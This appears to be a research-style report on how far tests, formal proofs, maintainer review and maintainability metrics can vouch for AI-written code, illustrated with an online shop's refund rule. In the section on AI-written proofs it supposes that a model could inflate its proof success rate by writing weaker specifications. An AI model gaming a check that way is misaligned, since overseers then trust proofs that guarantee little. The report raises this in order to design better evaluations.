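An oracle based on the shop's task is neither sound nor complete. It is unsound because it accepts a refund on day 20, which is wrong. It is incomplete because it would reject a program that correctly refused that refund, so a developer who happened to write the correct 14-day rule would see the tests fail. Running more tests doesn't help, because they all use the same oracle. No one can calculate how far *D* is from *G* either, because *G* is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases.

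Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications by the source of the oracle, which is the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. The largest group, 317 publications, used a formal specification. Another 245 derived the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relationship between its outputs. Another 76 relied on obvious failures such as crashes, and 56 dealt with the lack of an automated oracle.

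None of these is likely to expose the wrong refund window. The program doesn't crash. A relationship such as "if the shop accepts a refund on one day, it must accept one on any earlier day after delivery" holds whether the window is 14 or 30 days. Comparing the program with an earlier version would help only if that version enforced the 14-day limit. Barr and colleagues write that when automated oracles fall short, the final source of information is a person, who may know about expectations and norms that nobody has formally specified.

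### What a formal proof establishes

Formal proof is the strongest automated check. Someone writes the specification in a logical language, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step. The refund rule might look like this:

```
for every order o and every whole number d >= 0:
    accepts(o, d)  if and only if  d <= 30
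```

Suppose a specification allows refunds through day 30. Code that checks `days < 30` can't be proved to meet it, because that code refuses a request on day 30. Changing the check to `days <= 30` makes a valid proof possible, even if the business wanted a 14-day limit. The specification also doesn't cover who is making the request, so a program that let any customer refund a stranger's order could pass too.

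One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Its developers proved that its C code behaves exactly as its specification requires. The conclusion depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
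- About 340 lines of low-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- The kernel has started up properly. The proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

A separate proof that secret data can't leak from one program to another does not cover leaks through timing. For some processors, the developers no longer assume that the compiler translates the C code correctly, because an automatic tool verifies the translated code.

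A list like this reduces what people have to examine from thousands of lines to a few small pieces. The developers still review those pieces thoroughly by hand.

According to seL4, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. A functional correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so this record would not include cases where the specification itself was a bad idea. The developers therefore also test verified code, partly to confirm that programs can use the kernel as its designers intended.

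### Where verified software has failed

CompCert, a compiler for the C language, also comes with a proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Comparing outputs avoids the oracle problem, because nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, but it requires several independent programs that do the same job, and an online shop normally has only one refund system.

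"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, and every compiler tested silently mistranslated at least one valid program. Six such errors were in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, in the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not cover. Two more CompCert bugs came from a gap in the formal description of the processor, which set no limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Another tool caught the oversized numbers before they could do harm.

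The middle part of a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. At least 49 of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler, were in this part. They found none in CompCert's verified equivalent after about six years of computing time.

Ordinary testing also improved the unverified compilers. John Regehr, who co-wrote the paper, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no bugs. GCC mistranslated one program in the first million. In the second million, neither GCC nor Clang, another unverified compiler, made a detectable mistake. Testing and bug fixes had made the unverified compilers nearly as reliable as CompCert for programs like these, but only CompCert had a proof that also covered untested programs.

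*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers work together. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new copy |
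| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check was always true, whatever the program did |
| The protocols that coordinate the servers | 0 | |

Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in them. Unverified systems, even mature ones, have many protocol bugs. So the proofs seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered, though three prototypes are a small sample.

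Most of the 11 connection bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each client's request in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived first. Verdi also let a client add extra commands to a request by inserting line breaks, much as a customer can insert query language into the shop's refund search. In another case, code generated from a verified source crashed because it ran out of memory, which the proof did not cover.

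The specification bugs are more like the refund window example. IronFleet's servers ignored repeat copies of a request, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. With the same gap, the shop could pay a customer twice when a refund request arrives twice, even though its code has been proved to meet the specification.

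IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They also disagreed about whether "linearizability", the technical term for their guarantee, included handling each request exactly once. Two groups of experts thus expected different things from the same specification, which suggests that even specialists can find a formal specification hard to review.

Tools can help find such gaps. Fonseca and colleagues built one that disables parts of a program and checks whether verification still succeeds. It works like mutation testing but tests the specification. If the shop's code checked who owned an order and the proof still passed without that check, the developers would know their specification lacked a rule. As with mutation testing, though, the tool can't disable a check that nobody wrote, so that omission would go unnoticed.

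### Proofs written by AI

For a long time, the main objection to proof was its cost, which for most software exceeded the cost of bugs. By 2009, proving seL4's 8,700 lines of C code correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) puts this at 23 lines of proof and about half a day of expert work for every line of code.

Kleppmann predicted that AI would make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software teams. Language models suit the work because the proof checker rejects any false step and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and expects people will eventually ignore AI-written code just as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

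Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that formal proof now takes less human work. In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in the proof language Lean in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which originally took about 100 mathematicians and some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. Checking every step also exposed a problem in a published argument. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the problem by taking another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

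Lean checked the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, so people can trust the proof without reading them, as long as someone makes sure that the lines prove Fermat's theorem and not some easier statement. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics.

That comparison was possible because mathematicians had long agreed on the theorem's statement and had already written it in Lean. The shop has no trusted formal version of its refund rules. If an agent writes the specification, the code and the proof, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, just as it can in an agent's code and tests.

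There is some evidence that models can verify ordinary programs, not just theorems. Willison (2025) points to a March 2025 paper from JetBrains Research, *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, which found promising results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three verification languages. Models have improved a lot since then, so they can probably prove more programs correct now.

The share of programs that a model can prove correct is not enough to judge whether people can stop reading the code. A model could raise its score by writing weaker specifications, since it is easier to prove that a program meets a vague specification than a precise one. A better test would start from a plain-language request and a set of behaviours that people had already judged right or wrong. A good specification would allow the right behaviours and rule out the wrong ones, the same standard that Barr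 and colleagues set for an oracle.

### Is a specification easier to review than code?

Kleppmann accepts that if proofs became easy to produce, the difficulty would move to writing the specification, but he considers this progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. For a team that wants to stop reading code, the more useful comparison is between reviewing the specification and reviewing the code.

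A specification is clearly easier to review than the code when a complicated program has a simple purpose. A fast sorting program might run to hundreds of lines, but its specification needs only two conditions: the output is in ascending order, and it contains exactly the same items as the input. The reviewer still has to check that no condition is missing, because without the second one, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

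Other programs of this kind include compilers, whose output should behave like the source code, and file compressors, which should restore the original file. A group of database servers may have to behave like a single server. In each case, most of the code deals with speed or failures that the user never sees, and the required behavior rarely changes. Mistakes can also affect many users, so a proof is more likely to be worth the effort.

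The advantage largely disappears for business rules. The formal refund rule above contains `d <= 30`, and the code contains `days <= 30`. Reviewing the specification takes the same judgement as reviewing the code, but in a notation that fewer people understand. Much of an online shop consists of rules like this one, web pages whose quality is hard to define, and connections to outside services that the shop can't verify.

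The people who know the refund policy may not read formal logic. Kleppmann suggests that AI agents could translate specifications into ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. That may be optimistic if the same agent writes and explains a specification, because it may describe what it meant to write instead of what it wrote. It is safer to show people concrete cases that a tool has worked out from the specification. If one case showed that a customer whose parcel arrived on 1 June could still get a refund on 21 June, anyone who knew about the 14-day limit would object.

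A shop could still use proofs for a few rules that apply throughout its code. For instance, the refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid, and the money must go back to the card used for the order. Rules like these are short and stay the same when an agent rewrites the payment code, so people could review them once and require a proof for each later change. A proof of the first rule would prevent the shop from refunding the full price twice if a request arrives twice.

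These rules would not expose the 30-day window. Someone who knows the policy has to see that figure, which they can do by reading the task before the agent writes any code.

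## Would maintainers merge changes that pass the tests?

Even if the task gave the right refund window and every test passed, the agent's pull request would still contain a second routine for refunding a card. The shop's developers might reject it for that reason alone. In open-source projects, the maintainers look after the shared code and decide what to merge. Researchers have compared their decisions with test results, and one company has tried to turn a maintainer's judgement into an automatic grade.

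### Code that works but isn't ready

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small early comparison. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent could not see the tests the human authors had written for them. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time.

METR staff then read 15 of the changes, knowing that an agent had written them, and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had problems with formatting or types. One also had errors in its core functionality despite passing. The staff estimated that each of the four would take at least 15 minutes to fix, and 26 minutes on average.

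Four changes are too few to give a reliable rate, and the judges were not the projects' maintainers. Automated checks detect formatting and type problems, so a project that required those checks would have blocked three of the four changes before anyone read them.

### What maintainers decided

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI models, consists of 500 issues that people had already fixed in Python projects. An agent receives the description of an issue and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then checks the agent's code with hidden tests that came with the human fix.

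The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The AI-written code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, although they may have recognised an old fix or guessed from the style.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written fixes. They accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model. METR then divided each model's result by the human figure, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed.

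The adjusted gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points but ranged from 18 for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that person's strictness may partly explain pytest's larger gap.

Some features of the study favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common problem among passing changes in the earlier comparison. The maintainers also knew that the changes had passed tests, and Basili's work at NASA suggests that people read less carefully when they trust the testing. But continuous integration was not available for the old code, so maintainers could reject a change for a formatting mistake that the project's normal checks would have blocked. For a team that already has a full set of automated checks, "half" probably overstates what a person would still have to find.

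### Tests err in both directions

Some bad changes pass because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix modified. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the projects' full test suites on changes by three agents. Of the changes that had passed the benchmark, 7.8% failed, and ordinary continuous integration would have caught these.

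The researchers also built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass on either the human fix or the agent's version but fail on the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing changes. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these changes by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They extrapolated that about 11% of all the passing changes were incorrect.

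In one example, a geometry program wrongly reported that coordinates were imaginary when a certain setting was off. The person who fixed it corrected how the program identified imaginary numbers. The agent instead skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the program also stopped reporting coordinates that really were imaginary.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong changes that two versions of SWE-bench had counted as correct. One was meant to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The agent's code passed the original test, which removed values from both inputs, but stopped with an error when only one input had missing values.

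Wrong changes passed partly because the tests were weak and partly because the benchmark's software missed some test results, for instance when a test's name and result were on different lines. In SWE-bench Verified, repairing that software exposed 79 wrong changes, while extra tests exposed 92. A team that relies on a gate therefore has to check that the gate reads its results correctly, as Semgrep's "successful" but incomplete scans also showed.

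PatchDiff and UTBoost both use the human fix as the test oracle. A team deciding whether to merge new work has no human fix to compare it with, so it can't use these methods directly as a gate. They are more useful for showing how much ordinary tests miss.

Correct changes can also fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them:

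- **Tests that required a particular solution (35.5%).** One set of tests needed a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned. Any working solution that used another name failed.
- **Tests for behaviour that nobody had requested (18.8%).** One human change had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- **Other problems (5.1%).**

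OpenAI chose these tasks because its model often failed them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where a valid change had failed the tests. The two results are compatible, because an overly strict test causes a wrong result only when somebody submits a correct solution that it rejects. METR's check was also small and not random.

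OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on a second audit, that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI points out that people write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to fit every valid solution.

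For a team that wants to merge changes without reading them, tests that are too strict are usually less harmful than weak ones, because they delay good code and take up someone's time rather than letting bad code through unnoticed.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grade

SWE-bench takes its tests from old pull requests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark in which maintainers decide in advance what they would require before merging. It comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each one. The grading works as follows:

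1. The maintainer writes a short request, like one a human contributor might receive, and lists what a good solution needs.
2. Each item on the list is either a blocker, which would stop the merge, or a point of quality that only affects the score. The maintainer gives each item a weight.
3. Each item has its own method of checking. Tests cover behaviour, and commands run the project's build and formatting checks. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model judges matters such as readability against written instructions.
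4. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of items it satisfies.

One check runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. Tests that pass there don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix. Another method handles cases like `get_annotation` by having a language model adapt the tests to the names in the agent's solution.

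The maintainers also test their own grading. They look for a bad solution that passes, and they write a good one that differs from the reference to check that it passes too. They then write four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores distinguish them.

In a task from a C++ project, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning had several lines, the model used the function for only the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The printed text is currently the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the remaining lines would still go to the error output. The maintainer had made proper use of the function a requirement for merging.

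FrontierCode therefore automatically applies a judgement that a person has already made about one task. Spending 40 hours makes sense for a benchmark that will grade many models, but not for a pull request that a team will merge once. But some of the checks are reusable. Any team could run new tests on the old code, and the C++ project could permanently ban warnings that bypass `LOG_WARNING()`.

It is less certain how closely the grade matches a maintainer's decision. Lu and colleagues analyzed agents' attempts and report that their grading produced 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro's. A more direct test would give maintainers the finished changes without the grades, as METR did, and check whether their verdicts matched the grades.

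Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter grading in October. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the existing code, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. In the online shop, if the code for cancelling an order already checked who owned the order, such grading could require the refund code to check ownership too.

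At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for quality, so this score does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes. The share that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

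### Reasons for rejection

The faults in these studies fall into three groups, and automated checks could have caught some in each:

| Reason | Example | Could a better automated check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken behaviour | A fix damages another part of the program | Often, by running all the project's tests |
| Broken behaviour | Curve fitting fails when one input has a gap | Yes, if someone thinks of testing that case |
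| Poor quality | Wrong formatting or types | Yes, with standard tools |
| Poor quality | New tests that pass without the fix | Yes, by running them on the old code |
| Poor quality | Missing or inaccurate documentation | A tool can easily detect only that it is missing |
| Poor quality | Long-winded or confusing code | Only with a judgement, perhaps by a language model |
| Poor fit | Changes to unrelated files | Partly, with limits set for the task |
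| Poor fit | Warnings that bypass the project's own function | Yes, once someone has written the rule |

The maintainers in METR's study recorded poor code quality and failure to follow the project's standards under one heading, so we can't tell from their results how common each was. A better test score can also hide a change in the kind of failure. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the extra changes that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

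Poor fit is the hardest group of problems to check automatically, because it depends on what the project already contains and where its maintainers want it to go. The shop's second card-refund routine is an example. A reviewer who rejects it could add an automated check that only the existing routine contacts the card company, but someone has to recognise the problem before that check can be written.

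### Disagreement, feedback and newer models

Maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written fixes, all of which their projects had once accepted, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad. METR also tested whether fussiness over final details explained the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions, by counting a change as successful if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this looser standard. The models' scores were still only about half of their scores on the tests alone, so fussiness over details doesn't fully explain the gap.

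Maintainers also approve code with mistakes. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle cases that the merged version missed. In one project, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

METR's comparison was also unfair to the agents because each had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that agents can't write acceptable changes, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But one attempt is a fairly realistic test for a team that plans to merge changes without reading them, because no person will send a change back with comments. Any correction has to come from the automated checks or an AI reviewer.

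The age of the models is a stronger objection. The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. Current models would probably do much better on tasks of that size. FrontierCode 2.0 has newer results, but its tasks are deliberately difficult, so its scores probably understate how often maintainers would accept an agent's routine work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Those tasks were not pull requests, so the results are weak evidence about whether maintainers would merge an agent's code.

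Rising test scores do not reliably show how fast the gap is closing. In METR's data, maintainers' acceptance grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference lost statistical significance when METR included only the leading model of each period.

The projects in METR's first comparison were large and mature, with hundreds of contributors. Many company projects require less documentation and consistency. METR thinks it possible but somewhat unlikely that these qualities will matter less when agents do most of the later work, because both become more useful as a project grows.

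## Can a machine judge design and maintainability?

The online shop's second card-refund routine works, but it makes later corrections harder. This is a maintainability problem. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) quotes the international standard ISO 25010, which defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new needs.

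Most large programs also have an intended structure, or architecture, that defines the main parts and which other parts each one may use. In the shop, only the payments code might be allowed to contact the card company. Code tends to depart from its intended structure over time, often through small changes that each seem reasonable. Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, call this architecture erosion.

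### What the tools measure

A linter is a static analyser that mostly checks for style problems and simple mistakes. Quality platforms such as SonarQube and CodeScene also measure structure. They count lines, look for duplicated blocks and report dependency cycles, in which two parts of a program depend on each other and are hard to change or test separately.

The most widely used measure of complexity is cyclomatic complexity, which *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) defines as the number of linearly independent paths through a function. Here is a short function from the shop:

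```
def can_refund(order, days):
    if not order.delivered:
        return False
    if days > 30:
        return False
    return True
```

One way to calculate the function's complexity is to draw a point for each of the two conditions, the three `return` lines and the exit, and an arrow for each possible step between them. There are 7 arrows and 6 points, so the complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. For simple code like this, it is quicker to count the yes-or-no decisions and add one.

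Changing the 30 to the 14 the business wanted leaves the complexity at 3. Adding the missing ownership check raises it to 4, so the safer function scores slightly worse. This does no harm in practice, because tools usually warn only about much higher values, often above 10.

Some platforms combine several measurements into one score. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, describe three of these. Microsoft's Maintainability Index runs from 0 to 100, and any negative result becomes 0:

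```
(171 - 5.2 × ln(V) - 0.23 × C - 16.2 × ln(L)) × 100 / 171
```

*C* is cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the number of lines, and *V* is a measure of volume based on how many operators and values the code contains. The index largely measures size. With the other terms fixed, doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 6.6 points, while ten extra decisions lower it by only 1.3.

SonarQube estimates how long it would take to fix every rule violation in a file, then divides this by the time it would take to write the file, which it estimates at 0.06 days per line. A 200-line file would take 12 days to write, so it gets an A if the repairs would take no more than 5% of that, or 0.6 days. CodeScene checks Java code for 25 kinds of awkward structure, such as very large classes, and gives each file a score from 1 to 10.

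### What the scores predict

Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill compared automated maintainability scores with developers' opinions of 304 Java files. At least three professionals had rated each file, and they disagreed substantially about 17% of the files. CodeScene's score matched the majority opinion better than the average individual developer did, while SonarQube wrongly flagged many maintainable files. Two of the three authors work for CodeScene, but they published the materials needed to repeat the comparison.

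The average developer scored 0.88 on a scale that combines precision and recall, but a tool that approved every file would have scored the same, because 78% of the files were maintainable. A better test is how often a method ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above an unmaintainable one. The average developer did this 83% of the time, the best machine-learning model 97%, and CodeScene slightly less often than the model. Machines can therefore predict developers' general opinion of a file quite well.

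Predicting faults and effort is harder. In an earlier study from CodeScene, files in its worst category had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and changes to them took 124% longer. But long files have more room for both defects and awkward structure. *Does class size matter?* (2021) found that most measures of a class's design correlate with defects when taken one at a time. When El Emam and colleagues adjusted for class size, most of the measures they tested no longer correlated with defects. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) examined a mature library with about one decision for every four executable lines, so cyclomatic complexity added almost no information beyond a line count. The study found no support for a link between the usual measures and defects.

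SonarQube's individual rules are also weak predictors. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) reports small effects across 33 projects, and *Fault Prediction based on Software Metrics and SonarQube Rules* (2021) cites evidence that the severity SonarQube gives a rule doesn't correlate with faults.

There is better evidence about how hard code is to read. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. Cognitive complexity, a measure that penalises nested conditions, correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how difficult they found it. The results for whether they understood it correctly were mixed. A team could use such a measure to decide which functions to simplify, but a good score is little reason to merge a change without reading it.

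### Why the second refund routine is hard to detect

If the agent had copied the shop's existing refund routine and renamed a few variables, a duplicate detector would probably find the copy. But if the existing routine uses the card company's library and the agent's version builds its own web request, the two might not share a single line. A person or tool would have to work out what each routine is for to recognise them as duplicates.

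Even then, the shop may not be right to merge them. If it is about to move to a new card company, a separate routine for that company might be sensible, and the developers could delete the old one after the move. Otherwise, the second routine is just extra work. The code is the same in both cases, so no measurement of it can show whether to merge the routines.

### Turning a design decision into a test

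Once the team has decided that only the payments code may contact the card company, it can enforce the decision automatically. Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Patrick Kua, in their book *Building Evolutionary Architectures*, call a check of this kind an architectural fitness function. It tests whether a system still has some structural or technical quality that its designers want, such as a permitted pattern of dependencies or a maximum response time. For the shop, it might look like this:

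```
def test_only_payments_uses_card_library():
    for file in source_files("shop/"):
        if file.folder != "payments":
            assert "card_library" not in file.imports
```

Continuous integration would run this test on every change and block the agent's routine if it used the library from the refunds folder. It would not block a second routine inside the payments folder, or one that contacted the card company without the library. The shop could prevent that direct contact by running payments as a separate program and giving only that program the password for the card company's service.

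Teams can write similar tests to forbid dependency cycles or to stop web pages from reading the database directly. They can also use a method called reflexion models to compare the whole codebase with a diagram of its intended structure. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an industrial study in which architects often responded to a mismatch by changing the diagram instead of the code. A failed design test can mean the rule is out of date, so someone who knows the plans for the system has to decide whether to change the rule or the code. As with existing tests, a person should approve any edits an agent makes to these rules.

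In the shop, a developer would probably notice that a rule is needed, either by remembering the existing refund routine when the agent's version appears, or by later correcting a refund error and finding that half the refunds are still wrong. An agent could search the code for patterns and propose rules, but a pattern may be accidental. For example, the payments code may be the only code that contacts the card company today because nothing else has needed to yet.

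### How often reviewers raise design problems

Li and colleagues looked for signs of architectural erosion in five years of review comments from Nova and Neutron, two large parts of the OpenStack cloud software. They found 502 relevant comments in 472 discussions. The most common subjects were violations of the intended architecture and duplicated functionality, each in about 15% of the discussions, followed by dependency cycles in 12%. In one discussion, a reviewer pointed out that another module already had the same code and suggested moving it to a shared module.

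The 502 comments were 2.4% of those the researchers read, but the rate among all comments is probably lower, because the researchers selected most of what they read by searching for words such as "architecture" and "duplicated". They also read 1,063 random comments without any of these words and found seven about erosion. If that sample was typical, the two projects had roughly 2,400 such comments in total, which is only about 0.8% of all comments but one for every 16 proposed changes. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on those seven comments.

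Li and colleagues report that developers addressed 90% of the problems, but that figure includes changes they abandoned, often because the changes had failed automated tests. Developers fixed the problem and merged the change in 66% of the discussions. In another 10%, they merged the change without responding to the comment.

### Maintaining AI-written code

If AI-written code were no harder to change than human-written code, teams would have less reason to check its design before merging. *Echoes of AI*, by Borg and colleagues, describes a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants, assigned at random to the resulting programs, then extended them without AI. There was no significant difference between the programs written with and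 without AI in how long the second group's work took or in the quality of the result.

The experiment took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed code and answered questions while a developer put the program together. It doesn't show what happens when agents write whole changes and nobody reads them.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents change their own code over time. It gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code and later has to add other languages, which is harder if the original design works only for Python. The instructions described what the program should do, and the agent chose its internal structure.

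Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion as the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. They weighted each function by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines, then divided the weight of the functions with a complexity above 10 by the total weight. For example, if a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 (weight 200) and ten 9-line functions with a complexity of 2 (weight 6 each), its erosion is 200/260, or 0.77.

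They also measured verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or matched known wasteful patterns, and compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents' programs | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code lowered its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the repositories' average. But the number of stages it completed without failing any test fell from 29 to 18 out of 196. Of the three models given these instructions, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved between the first stage and the last.

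The comparison with the repositories is loose, because the agents' programs were small and new. The erosion score also depends on cyclomatic complexity, which predicts faults poorly. Two other experiments tested whether the code's structure made the next agent to work on it do worse, which would be more worrying.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. The new versions had to pass the existing tests. An agent then attempted a later task from the project, once with the human-written functions and once with the agent-written ones. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer tasks when building on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13 percentage points.

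Differences in complexity and length between the two versions of the functions did not predict which tasks would fail. A better predictor was whether the first agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors. For example, a function might return an empty value where the human version stopped with an error, and later code might depend on that error. Together, the predictors explained only a small part of the results.

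In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks from Python projects. Agents did 5.6 percentage points worse on the later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes than on the developers' changes. But in two-thirds of cases, the code with the agents' earlier changes failed hidden tests for the earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all those tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared.

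Both experiments suggest that changed or broken behaviour harms agents' work more than untidy structure does. This is good news for teams that rely on tests, provided the tests cover what earlier changes were supposed to do. However, the sequences were short, and half the projects that Pan and colleagues used had fewer than about 1,750 lines, so an agent could easily read the whole program. An agent can much more easily overlook an existing refund routine in a codebase of a million lines. Agents do perform badly over longer sequences. *Agentic Software* (2026) describes a benchmark, EvoClaw, on which success fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when agents had to keep developing the same code, though this doesn't show how much of the fall was due to structure.

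### Language models as judges of design

Unlike a duplicate detector, a language model can take into account what code is for, so it might identify the two refund routines as doing the same job. Models' judgements of general quality also agree fairly well with people's. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model's ratings of readability and organisation correlated strongly with human ratings, and its verdicts on whether code broke explicit requirements matched people's 85% of the time. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that models' judgements of code vary with the model, the type of task and the wording of the prompt.

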